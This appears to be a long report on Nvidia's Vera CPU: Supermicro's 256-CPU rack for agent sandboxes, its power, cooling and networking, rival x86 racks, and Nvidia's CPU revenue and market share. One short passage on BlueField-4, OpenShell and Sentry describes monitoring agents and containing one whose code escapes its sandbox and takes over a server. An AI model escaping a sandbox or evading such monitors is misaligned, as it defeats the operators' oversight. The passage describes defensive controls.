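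A second type of machine also protects the operator from faults and shortages. If the Linux scheduler problem on Vera affected some jobs, an operator that also had x86 servers, as Modal will, could have moved those jobs to x86 until a fix arrived.

Few operators will need to port everything. Christopher and colleagues report that Google could use its Arm servers effectively without moving all its workloads. An operator can stop when porting the next image would cost more than it would save. This image will often be a rarely used one that contains an old closed-source tool.

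## Sizing Supermicro's 256-CPU rack

Supermicro's rack holds 256 Vera CPUs, with 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads, and the company rates it for up to 22,500 agent sandboxes at once. Those figures appear in Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026) ("Supermicro presents liquid-cooled NVIDIA Vera CPU rack with 256 CPUs for agentic AI"), which reprints most of the October release in German. The rating is about one sandbox per core, but many operators could fit at least twice as many because most sandboxes are idle at any moment. Few operators are large enough to fill the rack.

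### Inside the rack

The rack holds 128 separate servers, and programs can't treat it as one large computer. ServeTheHome describes Nvidia's design as trays one rack unit (about 44 millimeters) high, each holding up to four two-chip servers. The 256 CPUs fill 32 trays, which leaves 16 of the rack's 48 units for switches and other equipment. The trays communicate over Ethernet because Vera's faster NVLink connection reaches only an adjacent chip. A single sandbox can therefore use at most the 176 cores and 3 terabytes of memory in its own server.

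Supermicro's rack closely follows Nvidia's reference design. Supermicro's page about the rack lists the same CPUs, maximum memory, memory bandwidth, cabinet size and type of network as Nvidia's specification. The October release doesn't give the amount of memory or the number of network cards, so the calculations below use Nvidia's specification. Most of Nvidia's figures are maximums, so a buyer should have the installed amounts written into the quote.

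### One sandbox per core

The rack is rated for 22,500 sandboxes and has 22,528 cores, which leaves 28 cores over. NVIDIA says operators often give each environment its own core, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year* describes the environments as "each running independently at full performance." The rating looks like a count of cores, and neither NVIDIA nor Supermicro has published a test that produced it.

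Twenty-eight cores are too few to run the operating systems of 128 servers. The host software would have to run on the cores' second threads or on the network cards, or take cores from sandboxes. If each server reserved two cores for host software, the rack would hold 22,272 sandboxes at one per core.

An operator that oversubscribes its hosts would run many more sandboxes than the rack is rated for. If sandboxes wait 74–91% of the time, as in *Sandman*, only about 2,000 to 5,900 of 22,500 would be active on average, and roughly three quarters or more of the cores would be idle. The table shows what each sandbox would get at three densities. The middle row assumes two sandboxes per core, as in the earlier oversubscription example, and the bottom row uses the density that DeepInfra reached on a full Vera chip with its own agents.

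| Sandboxes per core | Sandboxes in the rack | Memory each, 200 TB installed | Memory each, 384 TB installed | Network capacity each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 8.9 GB | 17.1 GB | 2.3 Gb/s |
| 2 | 45,000 | 4.4 GB | 8.5 GB | 1.1 Gb/s |
| 6.5 | 147,000 | 1.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.3 Gb/s |

Nvidia recommends 200 terabytes of memory for the rack and allows up to 400, a figure rounded up from 384 (256 chips with 1.5 terabytes each). At one or two sandboxes per core, the recommended amount covers the 2–4 gigabyte peaks that Zheng and colleagues measured. At 6.5 per core, it would not cover even 2-gigabyte peaks in every sandbox at once, so the operator would have to rely on the peaks coming at different times.

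The network column is less certain because Nvidia's specification doesn't give a speed for the BlueField-4 network cards. It lists 64 slots for them, one for every four CPUs, and the table assumes 800 gigabits per second per card. At one sandbox per core, all 22,500 sandboxes could then each download a 3.5-gigabyte image, the average size in Zheng's study, at the same time in about 12 seconds. The storage servers would have to send 6.4 terabytes per second, so they would probably reach their limit before the rack's network cards did.

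### How many sandboxes fill the rack

A buyer can estimate the number of cores it needs from its own recordings:

cores = open sandboxes × share active × cores per active sandbox / target use

Suppose an operator has 20,000 sandboxes open at its busiest hour, with 26% of them active and each active one using one core. To leave room for bursts, the operator wants the cores no more than 60% busy. It would need about 8,700 cores, or 99 Vera chips. Fifty two-chip servers would be enough, and a full rack would have more than two and a half times as many chips as needed.

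On the same assumptions, about 52,000 open sandboxes would fill the rack. If only 9% were active, filling it would take 150,000. The recommended memory would then come to 1.3 gigabytes per sandbox, and memory would probably run out before the cores did.

Reinforcement learning can fill a rack sooner. DeepSeek's largest jobs request up to 32,000 sandboxes. By this formula, one such job would need about 60% of the rack. It could need more at the start, when the attempts begin together, and its operator may leave more CPU capacity unused to keep GPUs from sitting idle.

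### Estimating the power

ServeTheHome says Nvidia has not disclosed the rack's total power, but Nvidia's datasheet gives a range of power settings per chip, which allows a rough estimate.

| Setting per chip | 256 CPUs | CPUs and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 250 W | 64 kW | 73 kW |
| 350 W | 90 kW | 99 kW |
| 450 W | 115 kW | 124 kW |

The last column adds 35 watts per chip for memory, as in the earlier efficiency comparison. It excludes network cards, switches, storage and losses in the power supplies. The earlier cost example assumed 1.2 kilowatts for a complete two-chip server, and 128 of those would draw 154 kilowatts. Until Supermicro provides a figure, about 150 kilowatts is a sensible allowance for a rack at the highest setting.

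A buyer with 100 kilowatts available could set all 256 chips to 300 watts. The chips and memory would then draw about 86 kilowatts, leaving some power for the network, though busy cores would probably run slower.

### Why the rack needs liquid

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Oracle's *Capacity Requirements*, a planning guide for data centers, allows 15 kilowatts for an ordinary rack and 150 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt. By that rule, the CPUs alone would need 17,250 cubic feet per minute at the highest setting, or about 8 cubic meters per second. The air would have to move at about 6 meters per second through the front of a cabinet 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters high, and much faster through the gaps inside the trays. The eight CPUs in each 1U tray give off 3.6 kilowatts, and the tray has very little height for fans or cooling fins.

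A liter of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same temperature rise. Oracle's rule implies that the air warms by about 12 °C on its way through. With that rise, 2.3 liters of water per second could carry away the same 115 kilowatts.

In Supermicro's system, the heat takes this route:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits directly on each chip. Coolant flows through the channels and picks up the heat.
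2. Hoses carry the warm coolant to a manifold, a vertical pipe that serves all the trays.
3. The manifold leads to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). Its heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids, and its pumps send the cooled liquid back to the rack.
4. The building's water carries the heat to a cooling tower or another outdoor cooler.

Keeping the two liquids apart protects the narrow channels in the cold plates from dirt in the building's water. Supermicro's largest CDUs handle 1.8 megawatts, enough for 11 racks at 154 kilowatts. A buyer with a single rack would want a much smaller CDU.

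Warm coolant makes the outdoor part of the cooling system cheaper. Coolant enters Nvidia's related NVL72 design at 45 °C, according to Tom's Hardware. If the CPU rack accepts the same temperature, outdoor air could cool the liquid even on a 35 °C day, without a refrigeration machine. Supermicro has not published the coolant temperature or flow that its CPU rack needs, and the building's engineer can't design the pipes without them.

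Supermicro calls the rack 100% liquid-cooled, but the company's cooling products also include rear-door heat exchangers, radiators that cool the air leaving a rack. The optional layout with NVL72 racks uses them. Some heat may therefore still reach the room, perhaps from neighboring equipment. Even 2% of 154 kilowatts would be about 3 kilowatts, so the buyer should ask how much heat the room's air conditioning has to remove.

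A building without suitable pipes can sometimes use a liquid-to-air sidecar, a large radiator beside the rack that passes the coolant's heat to the room. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes one for the NVL72, but the October release doesn't list one for the CPU rack. With a sidecar, the room's air conditioning still has to remove more than 100 kilowatts of heat.

### AC or 800-volt DC

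Buyers can connect the rack to an ordinary AC supply or to a separate power rack that supplies 800-volt DC. Batteries in the power rack can replace the building's uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps servers running during an outage. According to Hartware, the DC option frees floor space, can reduce conversion losses, and costs less to buy and run.

The losses arise because electricity switches between AC and DC several times on its way to a chip. A typical UPS converts AC to DC for its batteries and back to AC for the servers. Power supplies in the rack then convert it to DC again. With the DC option, the power rack converts AC to DC once and the batteries connect on the DC side, which avoids the extra conversion to AC and back.

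High voltage also reduces the current. NVIDIA describes a move from 54-volt to 800-volt DC inside racks. Delivering 115 kilowatts takes about 2,100 amperes at 54 volts and 144 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a given conductor rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts the loss by a factor of about 220, or lets the rack use much thinner copper. Supermicro doesn't say where its rack steps the voltage down, so a buyer can't tell how much of this benefit applies.

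The DC option would save little electricity on one rack. If it avoided a 5% loss on 150 kilowatts, it would save 7.5 kilowatts, or about $6,600 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hundred racks would save $660,000 a year and could do without a large UPS room. But *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) still reported an 800-volt demonstration as news in July, which suggests that few electricians have worked on such a system. A company adding one rack to a building with a good UPS has little reason to choose DC. A company planning a new building for dozens of racks should get quotes for both.

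The batteries don't need to last long if the site has generators. Running for five minutes at 150 kilowatts takes 12.5 kilowatt-hours. Without backup power, an outage would erase the memory of every running sandbox, and agents would lose any work not saved to disk elsewhere. The coolant pumps need backup power too, because servers that keep running without coolant will soon overheat and shut down.

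### BlueField-4, OpenShell and Sentry

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. It handles networking, storage traffic, security and monitoring data, according to Tom's Hardware. On a host without a DPU, this work takes CPU time from the sandboxes. A DPU also keeps network rules out of reach of the host's operating system. If an agent's code broke out of its sandbox and took over the server, it would still have to get past those rules.

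Nvidia supplies two programs for controlling agents on this hardware. OpenShell runs on the Vera CPUs and gives each agent only the permissions its task needs. The shop's refund agent, for example, might be allowed to read the project's code but not to contact the live payment system. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 cards, monitors agents from outside the host, and can isolate one within milliseconds if it breaks the rules.

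According to Supermicro's release, the two programs do this without using the host's CPU. That can be true of Sentry, but OpenShell runs on the same CPUs as the sandboxes and must use some of their CPU time. A buyer can measure how much by repeating its load test with OpenShell on and off.

### Beside an NVL72, alone, or as separate servers

An NVL72 rack has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 GPUs, but the CPUs also have to keep the GPUs supplied with work. Nvidia's 40-rack Vera Rubin system includes separate CPU racks for reinforcement learning and coordinating agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Supermicro offers an optional plan for placing its CPU racks with NVL72 racks, with a defined network layout and spare coolant distribution units.

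Supermicro sells NVL72 racks in units of 16, which together hold 1,152 GPUs and fit within a 5-megawatt power supply. One CPU rack would add about 3% to that power and provide nearly 20 CPU cores per GPU. Whether that is enough depends on how many sandboxes the GPUs keep busy, which the formula above can estimate.

Putting the two racks in the same room does little for an agent's speed. A message between two buildings in the same city takes about a millisecond, so even 80 tool calls would add less than a tenth of a second. One turn of an agent usually takes seconds. The practical benefits are that both racks use the same cabinets, cooling equipment and network design, and that one Supermicro team installs them. These benefits matter most to a company already buying NVL72 racks and training models with reinforcement learning.

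A company that calls another firm's model over the internet can run the CPU rack alone. It gets the same sandbox capacity but would have to install liquid cooling just for the CPUs, which is hard to justify unless it also plans to buy other liquid-cooled equipment.

The alternative is Supermicro's air-cooled 1U and 2U Vera servers. At one sandbox per core, a two-chip server can run 176 sandboxes. A rack with Oracle's 15-kilowatt allowance could power 12 of these servers at 1.2 kilowatts each, so 256 chips would need 11 ordinary racks. These take more floor space and cabling than the 256-CPU rack, but the buyer can start with one server and add others as demand grows. The two-chip model that Supermicro (2026) announced in March has room for six GPUs, so it could also run a small language model beside its sandboxes. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With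 Vera RTX Pro Servers* that other makers' Vera servers with GPUs should arrive in the first half of 2027.

Separate servers also limit the disruption from repairs. To pull out a tray from the rack, a technician may have to stop all eight of its CPUs, which would run 704 sandboxes at one per core. A leak or a failed manifold could stop the whole rack, so an operator that needs continuous service would need spare capacity elsewhere.

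An operator with fewer than about 20,000 open sandboxes should generally start with air-cooled servers, since the earlier example needed only 50 servers. The rack becomes attractive at around 50,000 open sandboxes, or when floor space is scarce and liquid cooling is already in place.

Nvidia has also announced a version of the rack for scientific computing, which Supermicro plans to sell. It has 192 CPUs, about 300 terabytes of memory, a petabyte of storage, and InfiniBand, a network for programs that constantly exchange data between servers. Sandboxes rarely exchange data with each other, so an operator of agents would gain little from that network and would have a quarter fewer cores.

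### Dense x86 racks

Supermicro also sells dense x86 racks. heise online describes one built from "Twin" servers, with four CPUs per rack unit and 160 in 40 units. With AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, the rack has 30,720 cores. heise puts the CPU power at 75 kilowatts, although 160 chips at 500 watts each would draw 80 kilowatts.

In July, HPE (2026) announced a rack with eight Venice chips on each of its 40 blades, for a total of 81,920 cores. ServeTheHome reports that HPE also plans a Vera version of the rack with 640 CPUs, two and a half times as many as Supermicro's. The table compares the four racks, using the SPEC CPU 2026 scores given earlier.

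| Rack | CPUs | Cores | CPU power at full rating | Throughput relative to Supermicro's Vera rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, Vera | 256 | 22,528 | 115 kW | 1.0 |
| Supermicro, EPYC 9965 | 160 | 30,720 | 80 kW | 0.8 |
| HPE, Vera | 640 | 56,320 | 288 kW | 2.5 |
| HPE, Venice | 320 | 81,920 | 192 kW | 2.8 |

Supermicro's Vera rack does about 22% more work than its EPYC 9965 rack with 27% fewer cores, but the Vera CPUs draw 44% more power. A buyer short of floor space might prefer Vera, while one short of electricity might prefer the EPYC. HPE's Venice rack does better on both space and power, with 12% more throughput than the HPE Vera rack at two thirds of the power. These figures are calculated from two-chip scores, and real racks may run their chips below the full rating. The figures also exclude each task's waiting time, where Vera's faster cores have an advantage over the dense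 x86 chips in the table.

Supermicro's newer x86 design, the FlexTwin, is closer to HPE's. According to Futurum Group's *HPE's GX5000 Delivers 40% Denser AI Supercomputing With AMD EPYC* (2026), the HPE rack has 40% more cores than Supermicro's, which implies that the FlexTwin has about 58,500. A buyer already talking to Supermicro can ask for quotes on both the Vera rack and the FlexTwin and compare them on the same tasks.

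Neither rack has a clear advantage in memory. TechRadar's *A server within a server* (2026) lists a maximum of 1.28 petabytes for the HPE Venice rack, which works out to 15.6 gigabytes per core. Supermicro's Vera rack holds up to 17 gigabytes per core, but only about 9 in the configuration Nvidia recommends.

### What Supermicro left out

Hartware's text ends with the statement that the rack is available immediately "on request", without a price or delivery time. The rough $10 million that Rallies reported may not include the CDU, the power rack or installation. Before comparing quotes, a buyer needs several other details from Supermicro:

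- The maximum and typical power of the whole rack. The maximum determines the size of the circuits and cooling, while the typical figure determines the electricity bill.
- The local storage. At 10 gigabytes per sandbox, 22,500 sandboxes need 225 terabytes, and neither the release nor Nvidia's specification for this rack lists any.
- The weight when full of coolant. ServerNews notes that Supermicro earlier introduced racks that can carry up to 2,500 kilograms, more than some raised floors can support.
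- The smallest order. Nvidia describes its rack as holding "up to" 256 CPUs, so Supermicro may be willing to deliver one partly filled.
- The repair terms, including how long a replacement tray or pump takes to arrive.

Supermicro can answer some of these questions during its site survey. In its plan for a related system, Supermicro lists the loading dock, clearances, floor strength, power and cooling among the things its experts check. The survey doesn't measure how many of the buyer's own sandboxes the rack can run. Supermicro tests complete racks before installing them, so a buyer could ask to replay its own recorded agent sessions during that test and make the final payment depend on the result.

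## Judging Nvidia's place in the server CPU market

Nvidia began delivering Vera in May 2026, five months before Modal and Supermicro made their announcements, and the first systems went to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle. How much of the market Nvidia has won is hard to tell, because its public sales totals combine standalone CPUs with those inside GPU systems.

### Five stages of adoption

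Companies use the word "adopt" for anything from a press release to a full data center. A buyer can sort such news into five stages:

1. **Offered for sale.** A server maker or cloud lists the product, which it can do without having a single customer.
2. **Tested.** A company has run its own work on the chip, often on one early machine.
3. **Ordered.** A customer has committed to buying or deploying it.
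4. **Installed.** The machines are running in the customer's data center, perhaps only for trials.
5. **Used by paying customers.** Somebody's business now depends on the chip.

| Company | Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | May | Received first Vera systems | At least ready to test |
| HPE | June | Announced a Vera server for the fall | Offered for sale |
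| DeepInfra | July | Reported tests with its own agents | Tested |
| AWS | August | Agreed to deploy Vera, partly as standalone CPUs | Ordered |
| Modal | October 19 | Reported tests and a plan to add Vera | Tested |
| Supermicro | October 22 | Introduced its 256-CPU rack | Offered for sale |
| Oracle | October 28 | Opened standalone Vera to its cloud customers | Open to paying customers |
| DKRZ | November 16 | Selected Vera for a supercomputer | Selected |

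In October, Supermicro was at the first stage. Modal was at the second and said it intended to go further. Oracle had gone furthest by making the chip generally available. General availability means customers can rent the chip, but it doesn't show that many do.

Far more Vera chips are probably running inside NVL72 racks. NVIDIA lists such racks at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Those companies bought a GPU system that includes 36 Vera CPUs, so their purchases are weak evidence that they would choose Vera over an EPYC or a Xeon for running sandboxes.

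### Customers and server makers before October

Ian Buck, who leads Nvidia's data-center computing division, handed over the first systems himself, according to heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider*. Channel Dive dates the deliveries to the week of Nvidia's May 20 earnings call. The handovers show that the hardware exists, but each recipient may have received only a few machines.

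The three AI laboratories are natural customers because they train agents with reinforcement learning, which needs many sandboxes. But they are not typical buyers. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, included OpenAI and Anthropic among them. A laboratory that depends on Nvidia for money and GPUs has good reason to accept an early CPU. Modal's test is better evidence of how the chip performs, though it involved far less hardware.

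Amazon's order is stronger evidence. On the August call, Nvidia said AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028, along with Vera CPUs, "some integrated with Rubin, others stand-alone." If all of those GPUs were Rubins, about a million Veras would come with them, since Nvidia pairs one Vera with every two Rubins. Nvidia did not give the number of standalone chips. AWS had an in-house alternative to those, since it designs its own Arm server CPU, Graviton. But it agreed to take Vera in the same deal that secured scarce GPUs, so it may not have judged the CPU entirely on its merits.

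HPE's server, the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12, brought Vera to companies that run AI in their own buildings. Burke (2026), in *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*, reports that HPE's John Carter promised to price the server within the usual range for enterprise servers. HPE also kept iLO, the management system its customers already use on x86 machines. An IT department could try one Vera server without new management tools or liquid cooling, so HPE's announcement is more useful to a small operator than Supermicro's.

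In November, Nvidia extended Vera to scientific computing. It announced that DKRZ, Germany's climate computing center, had chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell a 192-CPU rack for scientific computing, which 24/7 Wall St. expects to ship from early 2027. Climate models need memory bandwidth, so DKRZ's choice doesn't depend on the current enthusiasm for AI agents, but an operator of coding agents can learn very little from it.

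### What the $20 billion covers

In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had "visibility" to nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2027. An analyst asked whether the figure covered standalone chips or those already inside Vera Rubin systems. Huang answered, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU," according to TIKR's *NVIDIA Says Its CPU Revenue Sits Outside the $1 Trillion Forecast*.

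Kress contradicted Huang the next day. She told Yahoo Finance that standalone CPUs and those sold with GPUs could together reach $20 billion (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales*). Nvidia later confirmed the wider definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*. The total includes Grace and Vera, whether Nvidia sells them alone, on a board with GPUs or in an NVL72 rack. Citing $20 billion as sales of standalone Vera repeats Huang's version, which the company has since corrected.

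By August, Nvidia was describing the figure more cautiously. Kress said it continued to see "demand" for about $20 billion in server CPUs, while the company as a whole could not meet demand. Nvidia can count that demand as revenue only when it delivers the chips. In May, Kress had expected Nvidia to become the world's leading CPU supplier, but in August she said "one of the world's leading" suppliers. She also expected CPU revenue to more than double in the following fiscal year.

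The one firm sales figure Nvidia gave on the August call was for Grace, Vera's predecessor, which had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months. When the analyst Stacy Rasgon asked how much CPUs and other products would add to Nvidia's growth, Huang talked about types of customer and revenue per gigawatt of data center but gave no figure for CPUs.

In November, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of that, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). This figure covers three months of complete systems, in which GPUs make up much of the value, while the $20 billion figure from May covers a year of CPUs. Neither figure shows how much revenue came from standalone Vera.

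### Estimating standalone sales

Outsiders can estimate the split in two ways, which give different results. Dean McCarron, president of the market research firm Mercury Research, told Tom's Hardware in May that Nvidia was already on track to ship nearly 4 million CPUs in GPU systems during the fiscal year. A leaked Morgan Stanley estimate puts the price of a Vera in an NVL72 at about $5,000. At that price, 4 million chips would bring in the whole $20 billion, leaving almost nothing for standalone sales.

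Actual sales suggest there may be more room. Suppose an NVL72 rack costs $5 million. Rack revenue of $20 billion would then mean 4,000 racks with 144,000 Vera CPUs, worth about $0.7 billion at $5,000 each. Even with $5 billion from Grace, Nvidia would be far short of $20 billion in CPU revenue with one quarter to go. It would need a very strong final quarter, large standalone sales, or a higher price per chip in its accounts. It could also miss that total. McCarron expected most of the revenue towards the end of the year, and noted that the total depends partly on how Nvidia divides a system's price among its parts.

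If standalone chips made up a tenth of the $20 billion, that would be $2 billion. At the rough price of $10 million a rack reported by Rallies, this would buy about 200 racks of 256 CPUs, or some 51,000 chips. If they made up half, it would be 1,000 racks and 256,000 chips. A large cloud company would probably pay less per chip, so the same revenue would mean more chips.

CPUs remain a small business for Nvidia under any of these assumptions. Its data-center revenue was about $272 billion in the first three quarters of the fiscal year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, $20 billion in CPUs would be about 5% of the year's total. Nvidia can therefore afford to keep investing in Vera for years even if it doesn't succeed, and could drop it without much financial damage.

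### Shares of the market

Nvidia's $20 billion in CPU sales would be 40% of combined Nvidia and x86 server CPU sales, based on the figures in a Tom's Hardware article. The article's headline instead says Nvidia is taking two thirds of the x86 market, which the article values at about $30 billion a year. Although $20 billion is two thirds of $30 billion, Nvidia's chips are not x86, so its sales would come on top of that amount, for a total of $50 billion.

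AMD and Intel shipped nearly 20 million of their main server chips for data centers in 2025, according to Mercury. AMD's sold for about $1,325 on average and Intel's for about $1,125. Multiplying 20 million by those prices gives $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion, somewhat less than $30 billion. The $30 billion figure may include other kinds of server chip or be a rough estimate.

| Measure | Nvidia, forecast for fiscal 2027 | AMD and Intel, 2025 | Nvidia's share of the total |
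|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, with x86 at $30 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 40% |
| Revenue, at Mercury's average prices | $20 billion | $22.5–26.5 billion | 43–47% |
| Chips, at $5,000 per Nvidia CPU | 4 million | 20 million | 17% |
| Standalone chips, if half of Nvidia's revenue at the reported rack price | 256,000 | 20 million | 1% |

The table compares a sales forecast for Nvidia with its rivals' sales from the previous year. If AMD and Intel sold more in 2026, Nvidia's market shares would be lower. The last row is the most relevant to sandboxes because it leaves out CPUs whose main job is to keep GPUs supplied with work. It is also the least certain because it depends on an assumed split and a price from an investors' site.

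Mercury's figures also imply that AMD sold at least a quarter of the chips. Intel's data-center division had revenue of $16.8 billion in 2025. If all of it had come from Xeons at the average price, Intel would have sold about 15 million chips, or three quarters of the total. Some of the revenue came from other products, so Intel's share was lower than that. AMD's share of revenue is higher than its share of chips because its average price was about 18% higher.

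A count of x86 chips leaves out every Arm chip, including those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds. These companies rent out time on the chips instead of selling them, so the chips have no market price and a share measured in revenue will tend to miss them. A share measured in units can include them if the researcher can estimate how many the clouds have installed. Arm's reported share of servers can therefore depend on whether revenue or units were counted.

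### Why CPUs ran short in 2026

Kress attributes the rise in demand for data-center CPUs to agents. An agent's tool calls and the sandboxes used in training take far more CPU work than a chatbot's answer, which takes very little. Companies that had planned their data centers around GPUs found they also needed many more CPUs.

Memory became scarce at the same time. Burke reports that HPE's customers were already facing rising memory prices in June. In August, Kress said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She blamed the construction of AI data centers for much of the shortage. The shortage also affects Vera, even though its LPDDR5X modules differ from the DDR5 in x86 servers, because memory makers have to divide their factory capacity among the various types of memory.

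Memory prices can change the comparison between servers. In the earlier example, a terabyte of memory made up $16,000 of an x86 server's $60,000 price. If memory doubled in price, the server would cost $76,000, or 27% more. The Vera server's price would rise too, by an amount that depends on Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers. A buyer should therefore ask for both quotes in the same week and check how long each is valid. Nvidia's own price increases take effect in the first quarter of its next fiscal year, which begins around February 2027, though Kress did not say which products they cover.

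In a shortage, the delivery date can matter more than the speed of the chip. Suppose an operator needs more sandboxes by March. One supplier offers a server in February, and another offers one in August that would do the same work for 15% less. The operator will probably buy the first, because waiting until August would mean turning customers away. If that server contains Vera, the order will look like a preference for Nvidia's design, even though the operator chose it for its delivery date. Sales made in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what buyers will choose when every chip is easy to get.

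### Whether Nvidia can supply more

Nvidia's Chris Marriott told Burke in June that Vera was in full production and that he saw no supply problems, including in memory. He called demand for CPUs the biggest short-term risk. When asked in effect whether a customer could buy 1,000 chips on any given day, he said only that he hoped so.

Two months later, Kress expected supply to hold back the whole company until at least the end of its next fiscal year, in January 2028. She was more optimistic about CPUs, citing an "improving supply outlook" when she forecast that their revenue would more than double. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for that year from about 70% to 75%. Kerravala (2026) writes in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. McCarron also thought that Nvidia could sell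 well over 4 million CPUs a year if it secured more manufacturing capacity or moved some from other products.

Nvidia may not want to move that capacity. A rack of 256 standalone Veras uses about as many CPUs as seven NVL72 racks, which hold 504 GPUs. If Vera chips ran short, each CPU rack could delay seven GPU racks worth several times as much, so it would make sense for Nvidia to supply the GPU systems first. If Rubin GPUs or their memory ran short instead, Nvidia would have spare Vera chips and good reason to sell them separately. A buyer can't see which part is scarcest, so it should ask for a delivery date in the contract, with a penalty for missing it.

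### How the rivals are responding

AMD's main competitor to Vera is Venice. In the earlier comparisons, the 256-core version of Venice beat Vera per chip, and the 96-core version also beat it per core. An operator can buy both versions, the 256-core for overnight test runs and the 96-core for urgent tasks, without porting any software to Arm.

Intel has split its range in a similar way, with Xeon 6+ for many small cores and Granite Rapids for fewer large ones. It plans to follow Granite Rapids with Diamond Rapids. Modal's results should worry Intel in particular, because Granite Rapids did worse than AMD's Turin in most of the tests that included both. Intel's strongest advantage is that much software and many server rooms already depend on its chips.

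The big cloud companies are both Nvidia's customers and its competitors. Amazon has Graviton, Google has Axion and Microsoft has Cobalt, all Arm chips that their customers can rent but not buy. A cloud company that designs its own CPU avoids paying another company's profit margin, so it has a reason to steer ordinary work to its own chip and keep Vera for jobs that need faster cores. Amazon's order shows that a cloud company with its own CPU may still buy Vera. Arm has also begun selling a finished chip, the AGI CPU, which competes with chips from companies that license its designs.

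These Arm chips limit Nvidia's hold on its customers. Once an operator has Arm versions of its images, most of them should also run on Graviton or Axion, with some testing. This helps a buyer who worries about Nvidia's commitment to CPUs, because most of the porting work would still be useful if Nvidia dropped Vera, although the next chip might be slower. Moving away from Nvidia's GPUs is harder because many AI programs depend on CUDA, the company's own programming system.

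Supermicro sells Venice servers as well as Vera servers, and it introduced Arm servers for agents before the Vera rack, according to ServerNews. A buyer can therefore request quotes from Supermicro for competing servers under the same terms.

### The case for lasting share

Nvidia has a guaranteed outlet for Vera that no other newcomer to server CPUs has had. Every two Rubin GPUs need one Vera, so Nvidia will spread the design cost over a large number of chips even if few people buy Vera alone. If developing a server CPU cost $1 billion, an invented figure, that would come to $250 per chip over 4 million chips, but $20,000 per chip over 50,000, which no customer would pay. A start-up with an equally good core would probably fail for this reason alone.

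Nvidia can also sell Vera to the companies that already negotiate with it for GPUs to train models, and its CPU racks use the same cabinets and cooling. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro can sell the chip to everyone else. Vera was also fast in tests of compiling, Python and orchestration, which matter to many agents. If the number of agents keeps growing, the part of the market that needs fast cores under heavy load could become very large.

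Kress estimates the market open to Vera at $200 billion, more than six times the value of all x86 server CPUs sold in 2025. The estimate therefore depends on a forecast of what agents will need rather than on current spending. Even if the market only doubled to $60 billion, Nvidia would be an established supplier if it sold $10 billion of standalone chips.

### The case that Vera stays a specialist

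Even the people selling Vera describe it as a specialist chip. Carter praised Nvidia for choosing specific workloads instead of going after the whole market, and said the industry's earlier attempts with Arm servers had failed because they did not do this. Marriott said Nvidia had no plans for a range of 30 models reaching down to entry-level servers. Their argument is sensible, but it supports a narrow product, which fits poorly with a $200 billion market.

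The average x86 server chip sold for less than $1,350 in 2025, while even the low estimate of Vera's price is $5,000. Much of the market consists of modest chips for websites, file storage and office software, where an 88-core processor would sit mostly idle. Nvidia could win a large share of revenue without selling to most of these customers.

Vera's lead in running AI agents may also be short-lived. Turin, the AMD chip used in most of the tests, dates from 2024, and Vera's main competitor in 2027 will be Turin's successor, Venice. Buyers who chose Vera because x86 chips were late may return to x86 when supplies recover. Modal has promised only to send each job to the hardware that suits it best, so Vera's share of its fleet could shrink as well as grow.

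On present evidence, Vera is more likely to remain a specialist product, though perhaps a very profitable one. Its largest secure source of sales is Nvidia's GPU systems, and the standalone orders announced so far come mainly from AI companies and cloud providers that already buy those systems. Repeat orders from customers who had a free choice of chips would suggest broader success, as would growth in standalone CPU sales after the shortage ends, if Nvidia reports those sales separately.

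An operator can do well with a specialist chip as long as its maker keeps supporting it. Nvidia's published plans run through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 to a generation called Feynman in 2028, but a server bought in 2027 and kept for four years would need firmware fixes and spare parts until 2031. Huang's resignation in November adds some uncertainty about that period. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia has shown it can carry out its existing plans without him, but not who will decide what comes after them. A buyer should therefore get the length of support for the standalone chip in writing, from Nvidia or the server maker, before paying for the move to Arm.
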